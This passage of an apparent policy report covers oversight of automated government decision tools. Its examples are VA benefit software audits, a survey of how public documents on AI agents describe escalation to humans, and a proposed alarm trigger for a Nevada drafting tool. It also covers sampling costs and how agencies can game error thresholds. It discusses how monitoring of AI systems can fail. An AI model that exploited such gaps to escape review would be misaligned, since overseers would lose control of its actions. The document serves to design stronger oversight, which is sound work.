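A few such test cases, run after Australia's 2022 amendment, would have exposed the unlawful cancellations. An agency's contract with its supplier should require notice of model updates. EDPS adds that an update is a reason to re-evaluate the oversight procedure as well as the software, because reviewers may have learned to look for faults that the new version no longer has.

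VA's death-benefit software shows how quickly a sample can become outdated. The inspectors published their report on 30 April 2026. VA planned to move to a new platform that month and expected to add the promised improvements later, by the end of October. The inspectors had also checked 20 decisions from late 2025 and found similar errors, but those decisions came from the old platform too.

A fall in overrides may mean that the tool has improved, or it may reflect a fault in the data. The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed overrides in the software that staff use for veterans' disability claims and found that weak monitoring tools could send quality reviewers to cases with no override. VA released a new dashboard in February 2026 but was still testing it and aimed to finish by the end of the year (VA Office of Inspector General, 2026). An agency with unreliable records could investigate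 a fall in overrides that never happened, or miss a real one.

### What a complete trigger specifies

Many organisations promise that an AI system will "escalate" difficult cases to a human but do not explain how. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or changing bookings. Seven described escalation clearly, 43 described it partially, 10 were unclear, and 3 showed that it was absent. By comparison, 37 clearly described how the system recorded or monitored its actions.

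These figures show how rarely a reader can work out from public documents what would happen after an alarm. They don't measure how many agents lack a working escalation procedure, because the systems may have unpublished controls and 46 of the 63 documents were research papers, which often had no reason to describe an organisation's procedures. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and one researcher did most of the classification.

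Shi and DiFranzo argue that a handover is meaningful only if it is clear what starts it, who receives it, what evidence they get and what it stops. A trigger for government decisions also needs a deadline. The table compares the final stage of the disability rule with a possible trigger for Nevada.

| Part | Disability rule | Possible trigger for Nevada's drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Event | After support, the state again misses the accuracy standard and at least one speed standard for two quarters | 27 or more faulty drafts in a monthly sample of 300 |
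| Recipient | State agency | Agency head and an outside auditor |
| Evidence supplied | Standards missed, dates, accuracy and processing times | Faulty drafts, full transcripts, log entries, model version, results for each group |
| Deadline | 30 days to request a hearing | Two working days to suspend, 30 days to report the cause |
| What stops | The state's control over disability decisions | Drafting for the affected type of appeal |

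The recipient needs the transcripts because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, a person who sees only the system's summary may miss the same things the system does. The auditor is included because an agency head who wants to clear a backlog may prefer to dismiss the alarm, as VA's office did in 2020.

The timing of review matters more when a system acts without waiting for approval. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact becomes an ineffective way to manage the risks of autonomous AI. If a tool could stop a benefit by itself, the trigger would have to hold the decision until someone had reviewed it. With a drafting tool, the decision can be held before the referee signs it.

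The deadline should cover the correction as well as the investigation. In a separate review, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) found that staff had closed claims before corrections were final. It estimated that at least $964,000 a month in improper payments would continue until VA resolved the errors. It recommended an automated report to track cases still lacking a final decision. A triggered review in Nevada could likewise stay open until the agency had corrected the affected rulings and a new sample fell within the normal range.

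### Workload and false alarms

Suspending a tool also harms people, because claimants have to wait longer. If Nevada's agency handled 1,000 appeals a month at the old rate of three hours per ruling, a full suspension would require about 3,000 hours of work a month. Suspending the tool only for the 2% of appeals that involve transport would require about 60 hours. An agency that can suspend the tool for one type of case is therefore more likely to act on a doubtful alarm than one that can only suspend it for every case.

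Checking 300 cases a month at 45 minutes each takes 225 hours, or the work of about one and a half full-time staff. If the agency drew a separate sample of that size for each of 50 offices, it would need about 75 staff. It would also have more false alarms, with one or two a year at the limit of 27 errors and about 17 a year at the limit of 23. Staff who investigate 17 false alarms a year may stop taking them seriously. Small offices could share a sample, and the agency could do extra checks on any office with an unusual number of complaints.

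### Thresholds that never go off

An agency that dislikes scrutiny can avoid setting off an alarm in many ways. It can raise the error limit, check easier cases, stop counting certain kinds of mistakes, or set the confidence threshold so low that hardly any cases need review. If it recalculates the normal error rate every year, the rate could climb from 5% to 9% over four years without setting off an alarm, because each year's rate would become the standard for the next.

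It can be hard to tell this from a reasonable change. In March 2025, VA's inspectors told officials that nearly all the automated death-benefit decisions lacked a detailed explanation required by VA's manual. VA removed the requirement that month. The inspectors agreed that a short explanation may be enough in many cases, and staff who decided claims by hand had often used one too. But the change also kept thousands of procedural faults out of any future count without improving any decisions.

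A supervisor can make such changes visible by requiring the agency to report results under both the old and new rules for a year. She can also set the limit herself and have an outside auditor draw the sample, so the agency doesn't know in advance which cases the auditor will check. The agency's experts can still do most of the checking, as long as the auditor independently checks some of the cases they passed.
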